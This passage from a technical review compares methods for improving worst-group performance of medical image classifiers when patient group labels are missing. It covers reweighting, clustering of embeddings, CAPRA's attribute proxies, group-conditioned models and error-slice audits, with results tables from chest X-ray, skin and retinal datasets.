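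Another of their experiments shows how learning from errors can fail. On a task with online comments, worst-group accuracy fell as training went on, so the early network was not the more biased one. Retraining the last layer on the early network's mistakes gave 65.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.1% when it was retrained on cases where the early and final networks disagreed. Both versions used some group labels to choose settings.

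Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, combine the two ideas. They train a network on 80% of the training data and retrain its last layer on the other 20%, with more weight on cases that the network handles badly:

weight of a case ∝ exp(−γ × p) / number of cases with the same diagnosis

Here p is the probability that the first network gave to the true diagnosis, and γ controls how much more weight errors get. With γ = 4, a case with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of a case with the same diagnosis and p = 0.9. Computing the weights requires no group labels, but the team tuned γ and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

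They tested the method on pneumonia in chest X-rays from CheXpert and the NIH, where the source of an image was a misleading sign of the diagnosis:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.4% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 52.3% | 64.2% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 56.0% | 70.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting (with group labels) | 59.8% | 64.2% |

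Standard training had learned to recognise the source of the image and little else. The other methods made the worst group much better off, but a coin flip would score 50% in every group. None of these classifiers would be useful in a clinic, including the one with group labels. (The figure for Just Train Twice comes from an earlier paper, so the comparison with it is only approximate.)

Qiu and colleagues also found that a classifier's errors may not be enough to balance the groups. For hair colour, they trained a network to compute balancing weights from the first classifier's predictions and the true hair colours, but it failed. This is probably because a large group can have more errors than a small one even if its error rate is much lower. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. At the test error rates that Liu and colleagues report for standard training, 10.9% and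 52.8%, there would be about 2,500 errors for the women and 730 for the men. Upweighting the errors would then mostly upweight blond women. A small patient group could be just as hard to find among the difficult cases of a large one.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Just Train Twice needs no group labels in its four steps, but someone has to decide when to stop training the first network and how many copies to make. Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images that had group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% for the birds and from 81.1% to 40.6% for hair colour. Both of these lower figures are below the worst-group accuracy of standard training, though they had tuned standard training with group labels too.

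A small labelled set may be enough. With 119 validation images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on the bird task, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the validation images, so a set of 119 would include about 13. If a patient group made up 1% of a hospital's images, a random sample of 119 would include about one image from that group.

Researchers can also use group labels without meaning to. Luo and colleagues chose models by overall AUC on validation images, which can be calculated without group labels. But in the pneumonia and sex tests, they had built the validation sets with equal numbers from every group, which a hospital without labels could not do. Their method also needed very different settings from test to test, with the weight on disagreement ranging from 0.1 to 300 and the number of biased classifiers from 2 to 128.

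The best evidence on choosing without labels comes from the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. For each training run, they compared several rules for when to stop with an ideal rule that always picks the point of highest worst-group accuracy. The table gives the loss in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points:

| Rule for stopping | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
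| Highest accuracy in the worst diagnostic class | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall AUC | 10.4 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 30.9 | 5.1 | 15.0 |

Overall accuracy is particularly misleading for CheXpert because most of its images have a disease label. A network can misclassify most healthy patients and still score well overall, but its worst-class accuracy will be low.

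The rule can select a network that performs poorly on a group that makes up a small part of its class. Suppose 10% of pneumothorax patients have no drain. One network detects 95% of the patients with a drain and 40% of those without, so its sensitivity is 89.5%. Another detects 90% of the patients with a drain and 70% of those without, so its sensitivity is 88%. If both have a specificity of 92%, the rule picks the first network, even though it misses 60% of the patients without a drain.

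### The 2023 benchmark and its successors

The same benchmark compared the methods themselves on chest X-rays, with no group labels in training or validation. Methods that normally balance groups balanced the diagnoses instead. The task on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert was to detect any abnormality, and CXRMultisite is a third chest X-ray set, with a strong spurious correlation. The worst-group accuracies were:

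| Method | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.6% | 41.7% | 50.1% |
| Worst-fraction optimisation | 68.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 64.9% | 60.4% | 57.9% |
| Equal sampling of diagnoses | 67.5% | 74.3% | 55.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting, balanced by diagnosis | 67.1% | 75.8% | 60.8% |

On CheXpert, sampling the diagnoses equally raised worst-group accuracy by more than 32 points and beat Just Train Twice by 14, without any search for hidden groups. On MIMIC-CXR, no method improved on standard training by more than 0.1 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the type of problem in MIMIC-CXR, which is that some groups are rarer than others. The methods they tested helped mainly with spurious correlations and rare diagnoses.

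Part of the CheXpert gain may come only from a change of threshold. If 10% of patients are healthy, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients calls a patient healthy when the true probability of being healthy exceeds 10%, instead of 50%. Its ranking of patients stays the same. In the benchmark, models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower worst-class precision, which is the share of correct predictions for the class where that share is lowest. A change of threshold alone could also produce this pattern.

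A later method, diverse prototype ensembles, improved on these results on several of the benchmark's datasets. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, replace the last layer with a set of prototypes, which are points in the space of embeddings:

1. Train a network in the standard way and freeze everything before the last layer.
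2. Draw a random set of validation images with equal numbers from each class.
3. Place one prototype for each class and adjust their positions so that images lie closer to the prototype of their own class. The probability of a class is proportional to exp(−distance), so distances of 1 and 2 give probabilities of 73% and 27%.
4. Add another prototype for each class, using a new random set of images and a penalty for resembling the earlier prototypes of that class.
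5. Continue until each class has 15 prototypes, then average the probabilities from all 15 rounds.

The method is meant to let one prototype represent waterbirds in water and another waterbirds on land, so that a rare group need not share a rule with a common one. Retraining uses only images and their classes. To and colleagues report tuning the method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. In the trials without group labels, this presumably means worst-class accuracy, as in the benchmark.

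The method raised worst-group accuracy from 77.9% to 94.1% for the birds and from 66.5% to 84.6% for hair colour. On CheXpert it reached 76.8%, compared with the benchmark's 41.7% for standard training. Most of that gain came from the underlying network, which To and colleagues had trained for longer and with more varied versions of each image. That network scored 75.6% alone, so the prototypes added 1.2 points. Using group labels to balance the retraining images gave 76.0%, slightly less than without them.

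### From clustered errors to clustered images

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues proposed in 2020, clusters the training data to estimate the hidden groups and then runs GroupDRO on the clusters, according to Luo and colleagues. Later work on medical images kept the two stages but changed the training loss and the basis for clustering.

Shui, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness*, cluster cases by how misleading a first network's confidence is. Their method, Cluster-Focal, computes for each case

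gap = | confidence in the predicted diagnosis − correctness |

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence has a gap of 0.95, and a right answer with the same confidence has a gap of 0.05. The method sorts the cases into four clusters by this number alone, so a cluster can contain images that look nothing alike. It then trains a second network on the average loss of the four clusters. If the cluster with the largest gaps holds 5% of the cases, it still gets 25% of the weight.

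The second network uses focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss of each case by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability the network assigns to the true diagnosis. Cases it gets right with high confidence therefore add almost nothing to the loss, which discourages overconfidence.

The aim is better calibration, measured mainly by the average difference between confidence and accuracy within a group. In HAM10000, this error fell from 0.204 to 0.072 for patients over 60. In a second task, the network predicted new brain lesions from MRI scans of 602 people with multiple sclerosis. The error fell from 0.300 to 0.129 for patients aged 50 and over, while Just Train Twice raised it to 0.367.

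Diagnostic performance changed much less. For the older multiple sclerosis patients, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, rose from 0.604 to 0.631, while the score for all patients fell from 0.782 to 0.760. These changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

Only part of the improvement in calibration came from the clusters. Focal loss without clusters lowered the older patients' calibration error from 0.300 to 0.188, about two thirds of the total improvement. Focal loss with the true age groups gave 0.165, which is worse than the 0.129 with clusters. Shui and colleagues also ran GroupDRO on the error-based clusters to protect the worst one. In this trial, that did more harm than good, because the older patients' calibration error barely changed, at 0.301, and their F1 score fell to 0.535.

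In *Using Backbone Foundation Model for Evaluating Fairness in Chest Radiography*, Queiroz, Anjos and Berton (2024) cluster the images themselves. They take embeddings from REMEDIS, a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained partly on CheXpert. They reduce each embedding to two numbers and group images whose numbers are close. This gave 15 clusters for CheXpert and 22 for the NIH images, but left a quarter of the CheXpert images without a cluster.

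Some clusters matched sex closely. In CheXpert, one was 2% female and another 98%, which is unsurprising because networks can predict sex so well from chest X-rays. Queiroz and colleagues then drew equal numbers of images from each cluster. In the resulting CheXpert sample, the shares of men and women differed by 4.72 percentage points, compared with 9.16 in a random sample. For the NIH images, they differed by 0.24 points, compared with 6.4 in a random sample. The clusters matched age much less well.

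These gains of 4.44 and 6.16 points are in the sample's composition; the paper does not measure diagnostic accuracy. A more equal mix of men and women would not necessarily help, since rebalancing by sex failed to close the gap that came from chest drains.

### Hidden cohorts in skin images and mammograms

Masroor and colleagues carry the idea through to diagnosis. Their method, label-free hidden-cohort fairness, is the one behind Lemma 1. It fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the embeddings and gives the resulting clusters to a fairness method in place of demographic groups. Each distribution has its own centre, shape and share of the images. To choose how many distributions to use, the team minimises the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs fit against complexity:

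BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of images) − 2 × log-likelihood

The log-likelihood is higher when the mixture fits the embeddings better. If each embedding had 10 numbers, each extra cluster would add 66 parameters: 10 for its centre, 55 for its shape and 1 for its share of the images. With 8,000 images, the penalty would rise by about 593, so the log-likelihood would have to rise by at least 297 to justify another cluster.

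The objective for training the classifier is

average loss + λ × fairness loss

where λ sets the importance of fairness. The fairness loss can be the average loss in the worst cluster, or the difference between the worst and the best. Developers can also plug in an existing fairness method. The most successful was FairDi, the method from *Fair Distillation*, which trains a separate expert network for each group and then teaches a single network to imitate them.

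The team tested the method on HIDFairBench, a benchmark that it built from three public datasets. HAM10000 has 9,948 images of skin lesions, which the classifier sorts into benign and malignant. The scoring divides the patients by sex, by two age bands, by four age bands, and by sex combined with each set of age bands. Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs, is scored across six skin types, and CMMD, a set of 5,152 mammograms, across patients up to 55 and over 55. The averages were:

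| Training | Overall AUC | Lowest AUC in any group | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.8775 | 0.8213 | 0.1053 |
| FairDi with true demographic groups | 0.9014 | 0.8511 | 0.0824 |
| FairDi with inferred cohorts | 0.9050 | 0.8686 | 0.0666 |

FairDi did better on all three measures with inferred cohorts than with the true groups. The worst-served group gained more than the average patient, so the gap narrowed without levelling down. But most of the improvement over standard training came from FairDi itself, which raised the lowest AUC by 0.030 with the true groups. Using inferred cohorts instead added another 0.018.

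With four of the five other fairness methods, the cohorts also raised the worst-group AUC and narrowed the gap, but the worst-group AUC rose by only 0.004 to 0.012. One of the four, FairCLIP-OT, still had a lower worst-group AUC than standard training.

The exception was FaMI, which removes group information from the embeddings. Its gap widened from 0.0953 to 0.1061, and its lowest AUC fell from 0.8113 to 0.8106. The clusters differ greatly in how many lesions are malignant, so removing cluster information could also remove diagnostic information. This cannot fully explain the result, because FaMI's overall AUC rose from 0.8582 to 0.8668.

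Five of the benchmark's seven ways of dividing patients use HAM10000, so the averages mostly describe one collection of skin lesions. Its test set has about 995 images. Dividing them by sex and four age bands gives eight groups that average about 124 images, with fewer in some, so the lowest of the eight AUCs can change a lot by chance.

The results also depend on the clustering. On HAM10000, seven clusters, the number selected using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), worked better than three, five or nine for most ways of dividing the patients. Embeddings from two general-purpose models, CLIP and DINOv2, led to larger disparities than embeddings from the network trained on the lesions. Masroor and colleagues list more stable clustering as future work.

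### Why poorly matched clusters could help

Since the clusters match demographic groups poorly, Lemma 1 cannot explain why inferred cohorts did better than the true groups. The team also argues that combining attributes leaves too few images in each group. This may be part of the explanation, but sex and four age bands make only eight groups, one more than the number of clusters. The clusters may also capture the cause of some failures. In the experiments with planted biases, grouping by the cause and the diagnosis protected the worse-served sex better than grouping by sex did. Nobody has checked whether the skin lesion clusters separate images by a misleading feature.

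A simpler explanation is that the clusters rebalance the diagnoses. The table lists the HAM10000 clusters by their share of malignant lesions, with results from standard training. The last column is the Brier score of a classifier that ignores the image and predicts the cluster's malignancy rate for every lesion. For a rate m, that score is m × (1 − m).

| Malignant | Patients over 60 | AUC within the cluster | Brier score | Brier score from the malignancy rate alone |
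|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | – | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 3% | 26% | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 14% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| 19% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 27% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.176 | 0.198 |
| 36% | 65% | 0.61 | 0.226 | 0.231 |
| 66% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.196 | 0.223 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Most of the differences in Brier score follow from the clusters' malignancy rates, although Masroor and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign that the network is less reliable on severe cases. A cluster with no malignant lesions is easy for any classifier that recognises the cluster, while one with a mixture of diagnoses has a high loss even if the network works as well for its patients as for others.

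Giving more weight to the clusters with high losses therefore changes the mix of diagnoses. Suppose one cluster has 800 lesions, 3% of them malignant, and another has 200, 66% of them malignant. Malignant lesions make up 15.6% of the data, but 34.5% of the weighted data if both clusters get equal weight. Developers could make the same change without clusters by sampling malignant lesions more often. In the 2023 benchmark, sampling diagnoses equally was enough to produce most of the gain on CheXpert.

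The comparison with CheXpert is limited because HIDFairBench measures AUC, which does not depend on the classification threshold. To raise AUC, rebalancing would have to improve how the network ranks lesions, for instance by helping it learn rare malignant types better.

The clusters may also match age better where Brier scores are highest, though the match is poor on average. Patients over 60 make up 65% and 76% of the two clusters with the highest scores, so giving those clusters extra weight also gives older patients extra weight.

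A shuffling test could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would randomly shuffle the cluster labels among the benign lesions, and separately among the malignant ones. Each cluster would keep its size and malignancy rate, but its images would no longer look alike. The test resembles the one in which Liu and colleagues swapped the images in the error set for others from the same group.

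If FairDi did as well with the shuffled clusters as with the real ones, the mix of diagnoses would explain the gain. If its lowest AUC fell towards the 0.8511 it reached with demographic groups, visual similarity would matter. A stricter version would shuffle labels only among lesions with the same diagnosis and a similar loss under the first network, so that each cluster also stayed about as difficult as before. The existing experiments vary the number of clusters and the source of the embeddings, and one adds demographic data to the clustering, but none holds the malignancy rates fixed.

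## Trials that predict patient and image attributes

Inferred cohorts have no names, so if a classifier does badly on one cluster of skin images, someone still has to find out what those images have in common. Another approach predicts named attributes from each image, such as the patient's age band or the sharpness of the photograph, and uses these predictions as proxies where records are missing. The main trial of this approach on medical images is *Beyond Metadata*, in which Li and colleagues present CAPRA, a method that needs attribute records for only a small set of patients.

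### How CAPRA works

1. Obtain a predictor for each attribute, and write its best guesses as short tags, such as "age 55 to 64" or "fair quality".
2. Train a diagnostic network on the images and tags.
3. Use the small labelled set to turn each guess into calibrated probabilities.
4. Give each guess a reliability score.
5. Weight each attribute by how well CAPRA can predict it and how unevenly the network performs across its values.
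6. Weight each training case, and retrain the network's last layers with these weights.
7. Choose among the saved versions of the network.

Because of the tags, the finished network uses a guess at each new patient's age and sex when it makes a diagnosis. However, Li and colleagues advise using proxies for sensitive attributes for auditing and robustness analysis, not for direct clinical decisions.

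The calibration in step 3 mixes two sources:

calibrated probability = (1 − λ) × rescaled probability + λ × observed frequency

The rescaled probability comes from the predictor's raw scores, which CAPRA divides by a constant to correct overconfidence. Among labelled patients who received the same best guess, the observed frequency is the share who truly had each value. CAPRA fits these quantities on some labelled patients and applies them to others, so no patient's record influences their own probabilities.

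The reliability score measures how concentrated the calibrated probabilities q are:

reliability = 1 − entropy / ln(number of possible values), with entropy = −Σ q ln q

Suppose a predictor rates a retinal photograph as good, fair or poor with rescaled probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Of the labelled photographs it rated good, 60% were actually good, 30% fair and 10% poor. With λ at 0.5, the calibrated probabilities are 0.70, 0.225 and 0.075. Their entropy is 0.780 and ln 3 is 1.099, so the reliability is 1 − 0.780/1.099 = 0.29, which is low for a guess with a 70% chance of being right. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 would score 0.80, and three equal probabilities would score zero.

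The score depends only on the probabilities, so a predictor that is confidently wrong also scores high unless the calibration corrects it. This correction is hardest for rare values, because the labelled set contains few examples of them.

In step 5, the weight of an attribute is its trust score times its observed disparity, divided by the sum of these products over all attributes. Suppose there are only two attributes, image quality with a trust score of 0.9 and a disparity of 0.05, and age with 0.6 and 0.18. The products are 0.045 and 0.108, so quality gets 29% of the weight and age gets 71%. On BRSET, a Brazilian collection of retinal photographs, CAPRA also gave age the largest weight, although quality had the highest trust score.

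The weight of a case, before any cap, is

1 + c × Σ (attribute weight × reliability × excess risk)

where c is a constant and the excess risk reflects how high the loss is among cases with the same predicted value. Take a case with a reliability of 0.29 and an excess risk of 0.10 for quality, and 0.80 and 0.30 for age. If c is 4, its weight is 1.72. CAPRA then caps the weights and divides them by their average, so that a few cases cannot dominate the training.

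To choose the final model, Li and colleagues first keep every saved version whose balanced accuracy on validation images is within one standard error of the best. From these they pick the version with the highest balanced accuracy in its worst predicted group, measured on the labelled set. The first step limits how much average performance they can give up for the worst group.

CAPRA treats attributes one at a time because combining them soon leaves too few patients in each group. Li and colleagues audit seven attributes on BRSET. Even with only two values each, these would form 128 combinations, and a labelled set of 500 patients would average about four per combination. But treating attributes separately can obscure a failure confined to one combination. A failure that affects only older women, for example, may look mild when measured across all women or all older patients.

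The case weights also don't depend on the diagnosis, so poor-quality photographs, for instance, all get more weight whether or not the patient is ill. In the pacemaker experiment, reweighting by the cause weakened the misleading link only when the weights also depended on the diagnosis. CAPRA's own weighting step therefore seems better suited to handling rare or hard-to-read images than to correcting spurious correlations.

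### Fifteen comparisons

For the main trial, Li and colleagues skipped CAPRA's own retraining and gave its predictions to five existing methods. Four of these appear in the trials above, though GroupDRO had to use proxy groups because the true groups were hidden. The fifth, group-robust sample reweighting, retrains the last layer, weighting each case according to its estimated influence. The tasks were to grade diabetic eye disease on BRSET, sort skin lesions into seven types on HAM10000 and detect pleural effusion on CheXpert.

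The table gives worst-group accuracy without and with CAPRA, in per cent, followed by the change in balanced accuracy in points:

| Method | BRSET | HAM10000 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO on proxy groups | 51.5 → 69.9 (+20.5) | 20.5 → 33.2 (+39.1) | 48.1 → 61.4 (+16.9) |
| Just Train Twice | 60.3 → 73.2 (+4.7) | 27.6 → 41.0 (+13.4) | 61.5 → 66.9 (−2.4) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 65.7 → 70.4 (+1.4) | 26.8 → 28.0 (+0.3) | 77.7 → 74.5 (−8.5) |
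| Diverse prototype ensembles | 66.9 → 79.0 (+1.4) | 39.1 → 49.4 (+2.6) | 69.6 → 71.5 (+1.2) |
| Group-robust sample reweighting | 61.0 → 64.4 (−4.3) | 34.1 → 41.1 (−0.3) | 66.2 → 68.3 (+1.6) |

Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons and balanced accuracy in 11. The best result was for prototype ensembles on BRSET, where worst-group accuracy rose 12.1 points and balanced accuracy rose slightly. Four of the 14 gains were 3.4 points or less, which is similar to the variation the paper reports for each figure. Worst-group accuracy here leaves out groups below a minimum size.

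The exception was deep feature reweighting on CheXpert, where CAPRA made both measures worse. Without CAPRA, this method had the best results on that dataset, with a balanced accuracy of 89.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that the method had already captured most of the relevant group structure. That could explain why CAPRA did not help, but not why balanced accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

### Weak baselines and unequal access to labels

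Some methods did so badly without CAPRA that they were easy to improve. GroupDRO on proxy groups had a balanced accuracy of 33.8% on HAM10000, compared with 56% to 72% for the other four methods. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 48.1%, while *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 74.5% for GroupDRO with true groups on a CheXpert benchmark, though the diagnostic task may differ. CAPRA raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 14.8 points for GroupDRO and 5.9 points for the other four methods.

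The trial also has no results for standard training, so it cannot show whether any of these combinations beats an ordinary network. Several label-free methods failed to beat one on MIMIC-CXR.

CAPRA uses the labelled set to calibrate its predictions, measure disparities and choose the final network. The paper does not report whether the methods without CAPRA could use the same labels. Deep feature reweighting could have retrained its last layer on them, and Just Train Twice could have used them to choose its settings, a step that made a large difference on the bird task. Unequal access to labels could therefore account for some or all of CAPRA's gains.

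It is also unclear where CAPRA's attribute predictors come from. CAPRA "trains or obtains" them, and any obtained elsewhere would bring in further labels. The paper doesn't make clear whether the reported accuracies come from patients outside the labelled set, which it calls a "calibration and audit set". If they come from the same patients, choosing the final network on that set would inflate the results.

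Li and colleagues do not report a control in which the predicted attributes are shuffled among patients, so some of CAPRA's gain could come from the extra network parts or the additional training. *FairSplit* includes a similar test on photographs of faces. Training with shuffled group labels gave the same results as standard training, so the method's benefit came from the labels.

### What a small labelled set can do

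On BRSET, most of the gains from calibration came as the labelled share rose from 2% to 5%, and the curves then levelled off. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 patients, that would mean recording the attributes of 200 to 500 people. A group that makes up 2% of patients would contribute only 4 to 10 of them, so average results could level off well before CAPRA has enough examples of a rare group.

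Another experiment measured the effects of predicted attributes and calibrated probabilities separately. For prototype ensembles on BRSET, predicted attributes raised worst-group accuracy from 65.1% to 76.8%, and calibrated probabilities raised it further to 78.5%. For Just Train Twice on HAM10000, predicted attributes raised it from 27.6% to 41.0%, and calibrated probabilities raised it to 54.2%. Calibration therefore accounted for little of the first gain but about half of the second.

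*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022), an older method, makes full use of a small set of images with attribute labels. It trains an attribute predictor on those images and on the predictor's own confident guesses about images without attribute labels. It then forms groups from the predicted attribute and the known class, and runs GroupDRO on them.

The predictor usually becomes confident about common groups first, so training it on all its confident guesses would make it favour those groups even more. To prevent this, Nam and colleagues set a separate confidence threshold for each group. If the rarest group has 30 labelled images and 70 confident guesses, it contributes 100 images. A group with 60 labelled images then has its threshold raised until at most 40 guesses pass, so that it contributes no more than 100 images either. Each image's final label comes from a predictor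 that did not train on that image.

On the hair-colour task, the method used 993 labelled photographs and nearly matched GroupDRO, which had group labels for all 182,637 images. It also beat methods that used 20 times as many group labels only to choose their settings. The tests used everyday photographs and a text task, so the result may not carry over to medical scans. Still, this method would have been a fairer comparison for CAPRA than GroupDRO on poor proxy groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* also gets its group probabilities from a predictor trained on a small labelled set.

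Publicly available predictors could reduce the need for labels further. *FairLLaVA* (2026), a paper on medical assistants that handle images and text, proposes using them to fill in missing training labels. The predictors put 73% and 80% of patients in the right age group on two chest X-ray collections they had not trained on. Their mistakes may do less harm than random errors in group labels, because the predicted ages were off by only six or seven years on average and many of the wrong labels would be for a neighbouring age group.

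### The handheld-camera test

Li and colleagues also tested CAPRA on mBRSET, a set of retinal photographs from handheld cameras, which they had not used for training, calibration or model choice. They compared the full method with a simpler version:

| Version | BRSET balanced accuracy | BRSET worst-group accuracy | mBRSET balanced accuracy | mBRSET macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler version | 81.6% | 72.9% | 66.8% | 52.6% |
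| Full CAPRA | 80.2% | 71.1% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the disease grades. The simpler version was slightly better on BRSET, but the full method was better on the handheld photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that calibration and weighting make the network rely less on shortcuts specific to the original cameras.

The 2.3-point gain in balanced accuracy is smaller than the reported variation of about 3 points in each figure. The gain in macro-F1 is more convincing. Both versions lost more than 10 points of balanced accuracy on the new cameras. The paper gives no worst-group accuracy for mBRSET, so the test does not show whether CAPRA still protected the worst-served group there. It also leaves out the five other methods.

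### Measuring a gap with predicted groups

A hospital could also use CAPRA's predictions only to compare groups, without retraining its classifier. Li and colleagues checked how well CAPRA's groups matched the attribute most closely tied to failure in each dataset, and how large the performance gap between groups appeared:

| Dataset | Agreement with true groups | Gap between CAPRA's groups | Gap between true groups |
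|---|---|---|---|
| BRSET | 83.3% | 19.0 points | 4.9 points |
| HAM10000 | 81.7% | 10.8 points | 33.4 points |
| CheXpert | 70.5% | 22.5 points | 6.3 points |

CAPRA's groups match the true ones far better than chance, but they give a poor estimate of the gap. The estimate was nearly four times the true gap on BRSET and CheXpert, and less than a third of it on HAM10000. Random mistakes in the proxy would usually make the gap look smaller, so the overestimates suggest that the proxy's mistakes are related to the diagnostic errors.

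Grouping by image features alone gave even larger errors on BRSET, with an apparent gap of 38.6 points, and a smaller error on HAM10000, with an apparent gap of 51.0 points. CAPRA can point to attributes that deserve attention, such as age on BRSET or lesion location on HAM10000. The hospital should then measure the gap with true records from a sample of patients.

### Models that use the group at deployment

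Other models need the patient's group for every prediction. The simplest approach is to set a separate threshold for each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in AUC in any of them. At a shared threshold, however, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Changing the thresholds could reduce such differences without retraining, although the study did not test this.

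*FairREAD* uses separate thresholds. Choosing them to minimise the gap in error rates gave a gap of 0.129, compared with 0.176 when choosing them to maximise sensitivity plus specificity. Accuracy was 0.736 in both cases.

Predicted groups might be good enough for setting separate thresholds. Suppose a shared threshold gives false alarm rates of 20% in group A and 8% in group B, and separate thresholds bring both to 12% for correctly grouped patients. Suppose also that a proxy assigns 10% of each group to the wrong group. If these misplaced patients have false alarm rates of 26% in group A and 4% in group B, the overall rates are 13.4% and 11.2%. The gap falls from 12 points to about 2, but the misplaced patients from group A are worse off than they were with the shared threshold.

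*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) builds the group into the network by giving each group its own router, which assigns each part of an image to members of a set of small networks called experts. The idea of separate routers comes from *Distribution-aware Fairness Learning in Medical Image Segmentation From A Control-Theoretic Perspective* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2025). DuetMoE also uses the patient's clinical records. DuetMoE+, a variant for images without such records, gives extra weight to the patients with the highest losses within each group.

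Most of the tests involve outlining structures rather than diagnosis, and are measured by the Dice score, which is 1 when the outline matches the reference perfectly. For the optic cup, a part of the optic nerve that doctors examine for glaucoma, the lowest score in any racial group was 0.852 with DuetMoE+ and 0.850 with GroupDRO. DuetMoE+, which uses race at deployment, therefore did almost no better than GroupDRO, which needs it only in training. When the groups were stages of prostate cancer, the lowest score was 0.621 with DuetMoE+ and 0.481 with GroupDRO. GroupDRO's lowest score comes from only 11 patients, but DuetMoE+ also did better in the much larger stage T2 group, with 0.621 compared with 0.546.

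DuetMoE and DuetMoE+ need the group label for every new patient. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested missing or incorrect labels. When the group is the hospital, the label is always available, but a new hospital would have no router of its own.

HyperAdapt, from Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, uses the patient's attributes to adjust the network's parameters:

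parameters for this patient = shared parameters + offset computed from the attributes

It keeps the offsets small by building each one from the product of two narrow matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a full offset has 262,144 numbers, while two matrices of width 4 have 4,096 in total. On PAD-UFES-20, a set of skin lesions photographed with smartphones, accuracy rose from 66.1% with standard training to 72.6%. On Fitzpatrick17k it rose from 52.2% to 56.3%.

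The larger gain came on the dataset with up to 26 attributes per case, including pain, bleeding and the lesion's diameter. Some of these attributes add information that the image may not show. Predictions from the same image cannot add this information, so HyperAdapt's gains may shrink with predicted attributes. HyperAdapt has a way to handle missing entries, but the paper reports no test of how well that method works and no test with predicted attributes.

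Using the patient's group at deployment can also lower accuracy. *FairAdaBN* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) normalises the network's internal values separately for each group. On skin photographs, this reduced the difference in error rates between lighter and darker skin from 10.5 to 7.7 points but lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 84.7%. GroupDRO reduced the difference to 8.2 points with an accuracy of 86.6% and did not need the patient's skin type at deployment.

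In *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (2021), separate heart-outlining models for each racial group reduced disparities the most, but they too require the patient's race at deployment. The study's race classifier was only 77% accurate, so using it to select the model would have sent almost a quarter of patients to the wrong one.

*Incorporating Rather Than Eliminating* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test with predicted groups. Its model, FairMoE, learns from group labels in training, but at deployment its router uses only the image to choose experts. The choice is partly random, with probabilities that depend on the router's confidence, so a patient near the boundary between two groups can use experts from both. On Fitzpatrick17k, the F1 score rose from 0.449 to 0.486 for lighter skin, the worse-served group, and from 0.490 to 0.522 for darker skin. The paper does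 not compare these results with those of the same network given each patient's true skin type, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by guessing.

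## Audits that search for failing groups

An audit measures how well a finished classifier works, without retraining it. When a hospital has no group labels, an algorithm can first sort the images into groups, and people can then work out what the images in a badly served group have in common. Bissoto and colleagues ran this kind of audit on the cardiomegaly network that missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. They used 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpertPlus, a version of CheXpert with unusually detailed records.

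### How the search works

They simplified DOMINO, an algorithm that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. The simplified version has five steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each validation image with the general-purpose model CLIP, and shorten it by keeping only the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
2. Run the cardiomegaly network on the same images and record its predictions.
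3. Fit a mixture model with 15 groups. Each group has its own typical embedding and its own share of positive predictions.
4. Assign each test image to its most likely group.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the recorded diagnoses in each group.

The mixture model maximises

Σ over images: log Σ over groups j: P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(prediction | j)^γ

The exponent γ controls how much the predictions influence the grouping. Suppose the network flags 90% of the images in one group and 60% in another. When it flags an image, the prediction favours the first group by a factor of 1.5 if γ = 1. With γ = 10, the value chosen for chest X-rays, the factor is about 58. The embedding can still outweigh the prediction, because an embedding contains many numbers that all count towards the match.

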